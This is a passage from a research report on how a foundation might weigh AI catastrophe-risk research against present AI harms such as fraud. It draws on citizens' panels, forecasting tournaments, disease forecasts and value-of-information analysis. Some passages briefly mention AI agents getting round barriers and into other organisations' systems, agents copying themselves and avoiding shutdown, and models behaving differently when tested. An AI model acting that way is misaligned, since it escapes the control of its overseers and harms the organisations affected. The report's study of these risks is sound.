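The plan took effect in February 1994. It added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and three years later Bodenheimer found few serious complaints about the list. One reason is that the list rarely forced anyone to refuse care. The state applied it directly only to the 13% of patients whose doctors charged for each service. The others belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per person, and these plans often paid for treatments below the funding line, including a $75,000 transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour.

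Oregon's formula was useful because it produced a ranking people could see was wrong, which led them to say what they cared about. But once the commissioners moved items by hand, outsiders could no longer tell how much of the order came from evidence, from the town meetings, or from the 11 commissioners' sense of what was reasonable. The foundation could avoid this by publishing the formula's ranking first and then giving a reason for every change.

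A panel would also have to watch which projects its members' intuitions favour. The rule of rescue favours people in visible danger now, and a fraud victim about to lose her home is easier to picture than a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. But the public in Oregon also refused to let many small benefits outweigh a death, and that preference would favour the control project.

### Who takes part, and what discussion does to them

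Oregon's town meetings were open to everyone, but two-thirds of those who came worked in health care and two-thirds were graduates. Only 5% were on Medicaid, though the list would apply to Medicaid patients and not to most of the other attendees. Organisations representing Medicaid patients were active elsewhere in the process. The telephone survey reached a broader public, but it took about 4,500 calls to get 1,001 complete interviews.

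A lottery prevents the keenest people from putting themselves forward, but those invited still choose whether to take part. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people and 500 accept. The organisers can select 40 of them to match the population in age, sex and education, but all 40 may still be unusually interested in AI.

Online surveys can recruit many people cheaply. Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues paid 1,051 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to rate the importance of 15 CHNRI criteria. The participants came from 73 countries, but 66% were men, about two-thirds had a university degree, and their average age was 32. Ratings differed significantly between regions for 13 of the 15 criteria.

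Their answers also show why a survey is a poor substitute for a discussion. The averages for the five standard criteria all lay between 4.32 and 4.42 out of 5. Weights proportional to those averages would differ from equal weights by about 1%, which would hardly ever change a ranking. The survey let people rate every criterion as important, whereas deliberation is useful partly because it makes them choose among the criteria.

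One risk of discussion is *group polarisation*, in which people who already lean the same way talk each other into a stronger version of their view. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three subjects, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

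Those groups were politically uniform by design and heard no expert witnesses. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research that found citizens' panels with more mixed membership can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by how politicians and other elites frame a subject. So the foundation should not recruit its whole panel from victims' groups, or from people who already follow AI safety.

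The influence of the organisers' framing is harder to rule out, because they choose the witnesses and write the questions. The James Lind Alliance says its facilitators have no influence over the outcome. It uses three at each workshop and takes care to encourage patients who are less used to open debate to speak. These precautions are sensible, but only a comparison between workshops with different facilitators could show whether they work.

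Media coverage can also redirect a panel's discussion. In late 2025, Waind, Porter and Kashef, in *Let's talk AI*, held three workshops with 22 people in England about AI and sensitive data. According to DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026), the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar products, probably because they were getting so much media coverage. A panel on AI harms would presumably drift toward rogue AI agents if it met in the week of a news story about one.

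### Public deliberation on AI

The public first ranked AI risks for a leading AI company in June 2023, when a demographically representative group of 1,000 people took part in a two-week "Alignment Assembly" run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants saw pairs of statements about what matters most in making AI safe for the public and picked the one they preferred. They could also add statements for others to vote on. The assembly was closer to a survey than to a jury, since people could vote without discussing anything.

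According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also worried about misuse and about relying too much on technology that people don't understand. The report recommends creating evaluations for overreliance, which is close to a research priority. Overreliance fitted badly on the severity scale used by the 2025 Delphi panel.

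OpenAI was the assembly's "committed audience". According to the Collective Intelligence Project, this meant that the company would join a roundtable and "consider and respond to" the results. OpenAI did not promise any research money.

Later exercises included more discussion, but their subjects were less closely related to the foundation's choice. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado considered Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares them with control groups, so readers can separate the effect of deliberating from that of the news. The next month, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* asked 503 people in India and the United States how companies should use AI agents. Microsoft, PayPal and other firms took part, and more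 have joined for 2026. The forum is meant to guide products rather than research grants.

The Swiss university EPFL also held an assembly in November 2025, in which 40 citizens from French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). An EPFL survey gives some idea of the wider public's worries. More than 80% of respondents named hacking and cyberattacks as a major risk, 77% named deepfakes and misinformation, 65% privacy and 59% jobs (EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*). All of these are at least partly present harms. In 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance and the wider public discussed AI in Scotland (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

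No funder is known to have moved research money because of these exercises. The clearest follow-up came from DARE UK, a British research programme, which is using its 22-person pilot to plan a larger dialogue. Ordinary public consultations have done no better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risk, and found that policymakers neither sought out a diverse public nor responded much to the comments.

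The most ambitious proposal is for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want this assembly to represent all of humanity and be independent of companies and governments. They think rival companies and countries would slow down if each trusted the others to do the same, and that the assembly could be a witness they all believe. A panel on research funding would need far less authority. The foundation could promise beforehand to spend, say, $2 million of its $10 million as the panel recommends, which is more than OpenAI promised in 2023.

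### People who cannot attend

A panel can hear from a fraud victim who lost her savings, but not from people who haven't been born yet. Organisers have tried asking participants to speak for them. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues had groups of three play a game in which they could take more money for themselves or leave more for the next group. The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of groups without a representative for future generations and 60% of groups in which one member had that role. The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the idea in its planning, asking some residents to speak as if they lived there in 2060.

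Some countries have instead appointed officials to represent future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't overrule them. The first commissioner opposed a £1.4 billion motorway that the government cancelled in 2019, but the government also cited the cost, so her influence is hard to isolate. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and left it empty after 2006. Such posts depend on the goodwill of politicians, who answer to current voters.

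Panelists can represent future people best when it is obvious what those people would want, such as clean water or a small public debt. On AI, one panelist speaking for people in 2090 might demand caution, while another might demand faster progress against diseases that would otherwise kill those people. Extinction is even harder to address this way because there would be nobody in 2090 to represent. Panelists can only repeat what they already believe about whether preventing people from being born wrongs anyone, which is a question about moral weights.

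How much this matters depends on when the catastrophe would come. If AI systems escaped human control within ten years, nearly everyone they killed would be someone who is alive today, and a lottery could put some of those people on a panel now. The foundation needs someone to represent future people only if it expects the catastrophe to be distant, or if it counts the loss of people who would never be born.

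## Harms that have not happened yet: forecasting records and planning for unknown diseases

Since a citizens' panel can't supply *q*, the probability of catastrophe, the foundation could ask people who study the danger or people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both. The two groups' answers differ enough that switching from one to the other would reverse the foundation's decision.

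### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years away. Everyone made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. The organisers awarded prizes for good written arguments.

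Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, they used *reciprocal scoring*, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted these answers most accurately got the highest scores.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were:

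| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high, so in relative terms the two groups disagreed most about the near term, which they should know most about.

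Under the foundation's invented figures, the control project and the fraud project are both worth $200 million when *q* is 0.4%. If the foundation counts only extinction, the control project is worth $190 million using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and $1.5 billion using the experts' estimate of 3%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the subject by the time it came.

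The same discussion includes reasons for caution about the experts' figures. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. These experts may therefore have been more worried than others in their fields.

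The participants who best predicted other participants' answers, a test called reciprocal scoring, also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this test, only five people, put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may be weak evidence of how well they judge AI.

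The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much smaller the effect would be.

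The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources than about the risks themselves. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters in the final survey gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion. Hadshar attributes this to superforecasters thinking that AI was underfunded at the margin, even if nuclear risk deserved more in total. This agreement could somewhat reassure a funder choosing among catastrophes, but the options did not include fraud.

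### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores. Both groups expected much slower progress on AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
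|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

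Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

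AI has continued to advance faster than forecast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

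The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. So although the AI experts were less wrong about AI, that is little reason to put more trust in their higher estimates of catastrophe.

A survey after the tournament also suggests that disagreement about the speed of AI progress explains only part of the gap. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters put it at 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times the superforecasters'.

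The short-run questions tested beliefs about how fast AI improves. A forecast for 2100 depends heavily on beliefs that those questions didn't test, about whether a very capable system would have harmful goals and whether people could stop it.

If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will barely help distinguish a 0.38% forecast of extinction from a 3% one. The lower forecast gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the higher one gave it 97%, so the evidence would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. It would take about 112 such centuries, each independent of the others, to favour it by 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to compare the two.

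### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a more intensive discussion between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The institute described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The worried participants weren't a random sample of experts either, because they had been recommended by members of the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

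The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

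Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

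The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and worried participant by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

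That is a modest return, but both sides would at least learn from testing for these abilities. Most of the other top cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems.

### Why the Delphi panel's estimates are higher

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after a reader found an error in how it had framed a question about other people's predictions. In May and June 2026, the institute asked LEAP participants about AI catastrophes under a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at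 mental and physical work by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The survey closed on June 10, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems.

Experts in LEAP also gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event did happen by then, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by 2031. The table compares these short-run figures with the highest estimate from the 2025 Delphi panel on AI risks.

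| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.01% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.08% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 1% |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
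| Delphi panel, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable political or social harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference between their panel and the tournament partly to the definitions, since 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. If a disaster that kills ten times as many people is four times less likely, one that kills 800 times as many is about 56 times less likely. That would nearly explain the 61-fold gap between the Delphi panel's 21.5% and the tournament experts' 0.35%, but not the panel's gap with the superforecasters, which is more than 2,000-fold.

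The comparison with LEAP suggests that definitions are only part of the explanation. A single event that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would easily pass LEAP's test, yet LEAP's experts gave such events a lower probability than the Delphi panel did for just one category of AI risk.

Some of the remaining difference may arise because the Delphi figure is a mean, while the others come from medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. The Delphi panel could also count harm that builds up gradually or that nobody can measure in deaths or dollars, and its members chose which risks to rate.

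A funder who wants a value for *q* should therefore copy the definition along with the number. This is easy to get wrong. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that "forecasters" in the tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Fraud is much easier to forecast than catastrophe. People reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the forecast of losses by about half, but changes the probability of catastrophe by 2100 fivefold. Not all cybercrime involves AI, so the foundation would still have to estimate AI's share of these losses.

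### Two health projections

Some forecasts of unfamiliar health harms are old enough to check. In 1996, British investigators identified variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease caught by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Millions had eaten the beef, and nobody knew how many were infected or how long the disease took to appear. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the data were consistent with 63 to 136,000 cases among the 40% of the population known to be genetically susceptible.

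Britain has had 178 cases in all. The forecast range included that number, but its upper end was more than 2,000 times its lower end, so it was of little use to ministers for planning.

A later forecast had a narrower range but did worse. Screening of stored appendixes had found signs of the disease in roughly one sample in 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers in a population of 60 million. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, modelled what might happen if the disease appeared late in people with other genotypes and spread through blood transfusions. They expected a peak of about 11 cases a year, with a 95% interval from 1 to 65, and their median forecast was 390 further cases in total, with an interval from 84 to 3,000.

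Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, report no British cases since a patient who died in 2016. Their figures imply about seven cases since 2010. Even their pessimistic scenario, which adds 65 cases over the coming decades, would bring the total since 2010 to 72, below the lower end of the 2010 interval.

Precautions don't explain why the forecast missed, because the main ones (keeping infected cattle out of food and removing white cells from donated blood) were in place years before 2010. The high end of the forecast assumed that many symptomless carriers would spread the disease. But researchers also found abnormal appendixes among samples taken before the cattle epidemic and from people born after the food controls, so a positive sample may not indicate someone who can spread the disease. A 95% interval covers uncertainty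 about the numbers inside a model, but not the possibility that its assumptions about the disease are wrong.

Roberts and colleagues now expect 2.7 more cases, with a 48% chance of none. Their forecast may be too low. When they fitted their model only to data up to 2010, it predicted 1.6 further cases in the main susceptible group, but six occurred. A different assumption about very long incubation periods also raises their current forecast to 6.6 cases.

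In 2014 a review the British government commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050 from antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth argued in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance by 2050?* (2016) that this figure relied on limited data about current infections and on a scenario in which resistance rose sharply and the number of infections doubled.

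In 2024 the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project published a forecast in *The Lancet* of 1.91 million deaths *attributable* to resistance in 2050 (interval 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million deaths *associated* with it (6.85 to 9.65 million). Attributable deaths are those that would be avoided if the same people caught the same infections but the drugs worked, while associated deaths are those that would be avoided if they had no infection at all.

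Nobody will know until 2050 which forecast was closest. But the choice of comparison alone changes the total by a factor of four, even when everyone agrees about every patient. Anyone estimating the burden of AI-enabled fraud has to make the same choice.

### Planning without a burden figure

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses criteria other than burden to prioritize research on diseases that have killed few people so far. It began keeping a list of priority diseases after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, which began before any vaccine was approved and killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. A disease on the list must be capable of causing an international emergency and must lack adequate drugs and vaccines. The second condition excludes influenza, which is dangerous but already has large research programmes. In the foundation's terms, WHO considers the possible size of the harm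 and whether other people's work will avert it anyway.

Specialists then scored the candidates using a method that does not require a forecast of how many people will die. They rated each disease on how easily it spreads between people, how often it kills, how likely animals are to pass it on, how hard it is to detect and control, and how much it would disrupt society. They weighted these criteria by comparing them in pairs, and a committee reviewed the results.

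The 2018 list had eight entries. Seven were known diseases or groups of diseases, such as Lassa fever, the Ebola and Marburg virus diseases, and the coronavirus diseases MERS and SARS. The eighth was *Disease X*, which stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to make people ill.

The blank entry on the list was meant to justify work that would help against many possible diseases, since nobody can develop a vaccine for a disease that hasn't been identified. Such work includes tests that laboratories can adapt quickly, clinical trials designed in advance, and *vaccine platforms*, which are production methods that stay the same while developers swap in the part specific to a new germ.

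In 2024 WHO extended this idea to whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists assessed over 1,600 viruses and bacteria. For each important family, they looked for a *prototype*, a member that researchers can study to learn about the whole family.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose 100 viruses belong to five families of 20, and each is equally likely to cause the next pandemic. A funder that can afford five projects could develop vaccines against five particular viruses, with a 5% chance that one of them causes the pandemic. Or it could study one prototype virus in each family. If what it learns applies to half of each prototype's relatives, the funder has about a 52% chance of a useful start. The prototypes are the better investment if a useful start is worth more than about a tenth of a finished vaccine.

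The approach depends on how much of what is learned about one pathogen applies to others in its family. It also produces longer lists, such as the more than 30 priority pathogens named in the 2024 report.

### What COVID-19 showed

COVID-19 arrived less than two years after WHO added Disease X to its list. The virus was new, but researchers working on MERS, another coronavirus, had already learned how to stabilise the spike protein that most of the vaccines later targeted. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose in March, and British and American regulators authorised a vaccine in December.

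This is good evidence for studying virus families, though it is only one case and involved some luck. SARS and MERS had appeared since 2002 and drawn attention to coronaviruses. BioNTech, which developed another vaccine, had worked mainly on cancer. Everyone would have started more slowly if the virus had come from a family that few people had studied.

Other kinds of preparation did badly. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death rates in the pandemic. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* notes that the pandemic strained health systems even in countries praised as models of readiness. Vaccines also reached poor countries late. In the foundation's formula, the research had a high probability of success, *p*, but uptake, *u*, was far lower, and a better forecast of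 the next virus would not have raised it.

### Experts and ChatGPT on the next pandemic

The International Society of Global Health used the CHNRI scoring method in 2023 to set research priorities for future pandemics. Its members proposed 163 distinct ideas, and 42 members scored them. The organisers replaced the usual criterion of effectiveness with the potential for a "paradigm shift", which should have helped unconventional research.

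It made little difference. No idea scored above 77% for its potential to change how people approach the problem, while the best scores on the other four criteria were between 89% and 95%. The top idea overall was to find ways to increase production of vaccines and medicines in low- and middle-income countries. Better support from international organisations came second, and faster, more accurate surveillance third. Only one of the 21 ideas classed as innovation and new technology reached the top 20. Despite the exercise's long horizon, its priorities look much like a list of what had gone wrong in the previous three years.

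The order of the top ten is also uncertain. The first idea scored 86%, with a 95% interval from 80.5% to 90%. The tenth scored 80%, with an interval from 74% to 85%.

The organisers then asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to rank the greatest research priorities for pandemic preparedness, and it listed 14. Vaccine development came first, including new platforms and vaccines against many strains, followed by antiviral drugs and surveillance. ChatGPT ranked "One Health" research, which connects human, animal and environmental health, fifth, while the experts ranked their most closely related idea 20th. ChatGPT put supply chains ninth, and the experts put them fourth.

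The comparison with ChatGPT is weak support for the researchers' conclusions, although they saw "striking similarities" and thought it strengthened them. ChatGPT gave broad headings and the experts scored specific projects, so almost any sensible list would overlap with both. The organisers also asked ChatGPT only once, so they couldn't tell how much the order would vary. And ChatGPT had learned from writing by people in the same field, so its agreement isn't independent.

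The differences between the lists are more useful. ChatGPT's list began with the kind of discovery research that had helped against a new virus, and the experts' list began with production and access, which had failed. A funder would want both kinds of work and might have missed one by asking only one source. Rudan now says the CHNRI method can use AI as a partner at every step. If the foundation tried this, it would have to watch for a conflict of interest, because it would be using a company's product to rank research into the dangers of that company's products.

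### Where the comparison with pandemics breaks down

The world has had five pandemics in the roughly 109 years since 1918 (four of influenza, plus COVID-19), or about one every 22 years. Five events are enough for a rough estimate of the annual rate, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 11%. Another pandemic is not a speculative harm, although nobody knows which virus will cause it.

No such record exists for loss of control over AI. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*T*. If capable AI agents have existed for three years without a catastrophe, the limit is one catastrophe a year, which corresponds to a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rules out very little, and even this limit assumes that the danger stays constant while the agents improve.

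Biology also limits what a new virus can do. It has to enter human cells and spread from one person to the next, and it probably resembles a virus that laboratories already store. AI systems have no equivalent of virus families. Researchers can group failures by type, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions, but they don't know whether a remedy that works on one generation of models will work on the next. Unlike a virus, a more capable model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

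AI harms are easier to prepare for than unknown diseases in some ways. The few companies that build the most capable systems can inspect, alter or withdraw them, which nobody can do with the viruses in wild bats. Researchers can also measure *precursor behaviour*, milder forms of the conduct they fear, before it does much harm. One example is the way agents got around barriers in 2026.

Such measurements can make a forecast more specific. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that language models had passed certain tests of ability. The experts' second estimates were substantially higher. These probabilities are still opinions, but anyone can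 see whether the models pass the tests, so a funder can agree in advance to spend more if they do.

Testing models for dangerous abilities works best where the route from ability to harm is fairly well understood. Biologists know a lot about what it takes to start an epidemic, so they can say which steps are hard and whether a model helps with them. People disagree, however, about the steps by which an AI agent could escape its operators and cause a catastrophe. Even if a test showed that an agent can copy itself to another computer, the sceptics and the worried group could still draw different conclusions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

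The foundation could borrow WHO's approach by keeping a short list of dangerous behaviours, with one entry left blank for failures nobody has thought of. It would score each behaviour on how much damage it could do, how hard it is to detect, how close current models come to it and whether anyone is already working on it. The scores would help the foundation choose between projects on AI agents, but not decide how much money to take from fraud detection to pay for them. Likewise, WHO ranks Lassa fever against Ebola in its list but has never ranked Disease X against malaria.

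## Decision models for deep uncertainty

WHO can keep malaria and Disease X on separate lists, but the foundation has a single grant to make. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when people can't agree on the probabilities. These rules lead to different choices on the same problem, and each choice depends on a value judgement that is easy to miss.

### Two agendas and one disputed probability

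Suppose $10 million buys one of two research agendas. Agenda A averts 10,000 DALYs of present harm. Agenda B lowers *q*, the probability of a catastrophe, by 1% of whatever it is now, for instance from 20% to 19.8%. The catastrophe would cost 30 million DALYs, or about 750,000 deaths with 40 years of life remaining each. (These are new invented figures, simpler than the earlier ones for fraud and control.) If *c* is the cut in the probability, agenda B averts:

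*B* = *c* × *q* × 30 million DALYs

With a 1% cut this is 300,000 × *q*, so the agendas tie when *q* is 3.3%. The outer columns of the table are close to the final positions of the sceptics and the worried group after eight weeks of argument.

| Cut, *c* | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 3.3% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

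Agenda B is better than A whenever *c* × *q* is more than 1 in 3,000. A sceptic who puts *q* at 0.1% should fund A even if agenda B would cut the risk by 10%. Someone who puts *q* at 20% should also fund A if the cut is below about 0.17%, so a high *q* isn't enough to justify agenda B. If the cut is below 0.033%, A is better even if the catastrophe is certain to happen without agenda B.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a loss of 320 billion DALYs, and agenda B cut the risk by 1%, the agendas would tie at a probability of about 1 in 320,000. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is correct for the foundation's choice, because with the same 1% cut, agenda B would avert about 19 million DALYs at the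 lower probability and 480 million at the higher one, both far more than agenda A's 10,000. It would then be more useful to argue about *c*, because even at the lower probability, B would lose only if the research cut the risk by less than about one part in 190,000 or increased it.

### The value of finding out first

If the foundation doesn't know *q*, it could pay for a study before choosing. Health economists calculate whether such a study is worthwhile. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* explains that a wrong choice under a fixed budget leaves people less healthy than they could have been, so evidence that prevents wrong choices has a measurable value.

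Suppose the foundation thinks that 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be the right value of *q*. Agenda B then averts 30,150 DALYs on average, and the foundation funds it. If the foundation could learn the right value first, it would fund A in one case and B in the other, and avert (10,000 + 60,000) / 2 = 35,000 DALYs on average. The difference of 4,850 DALYs is the *expected value of perfect information*. All of it comes from the case in which *q* is 0.1% and the foundation would otherwise have funded B, the less effective agenda.

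If results rise in proportion to spending, $8.6 million spent with perfect knowledge averts as many DALYs as $10 million spent without it. The foundation should therefore pay at most $1.4 million for a perfect study, and less for a real one. The study could cost more than that if other funders shared the cost. Ten foundations facing the same choice could all use the same answer, which would be worth 48,500 DALYs in total.

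*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to estimate the value of research when several quantities are uncertain. In its example, halving air pollution from transport would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Researchers could narrow that range by measuring pollution levels, traffic's share of the pollution, or how pollution affects the risk of stroke. The *expected value of partial perfect information* is the value of learning one of these quantities exactly while the others stay uncertain.

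To compare the value of learning *q* and *c*, suppose *c* is independent of *q* and equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which still averages 1%. Learning *q* alone is still worth 4,850 DALYs. Learning *c* alone is worth about 3,490, because at 0.1% agenda B averages only 3,015 DALYs and the foundation would switch to A. Learning both is worth 5,850. Learning *c* is therefore worth nearly three-quarters as much as learning *q*, and people who argue only about *q* may be neglecting the easier study. Researchers can at least begin to study *c* now, by checking whether a method that controls one generation of AI agents still controls the next.

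These values depend on how likely the foundation thinks each possible *q* is. If it thought there was a 1% chance that *q* is 20%, it would fund A, and perfect information would be worth 500 DALYs. If it thought the chance was 99%, it would fund B, and the information would be worth 97 DALYs. The value peaks at about 8,100 DALYs, when the chance is 16% and the foundation has no preference between the agendas. An undecided foundation therefore has much more reason to pay for evidence about *q* than people who are nearly certain of it, who have little.

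### What imperfect evidence is worth

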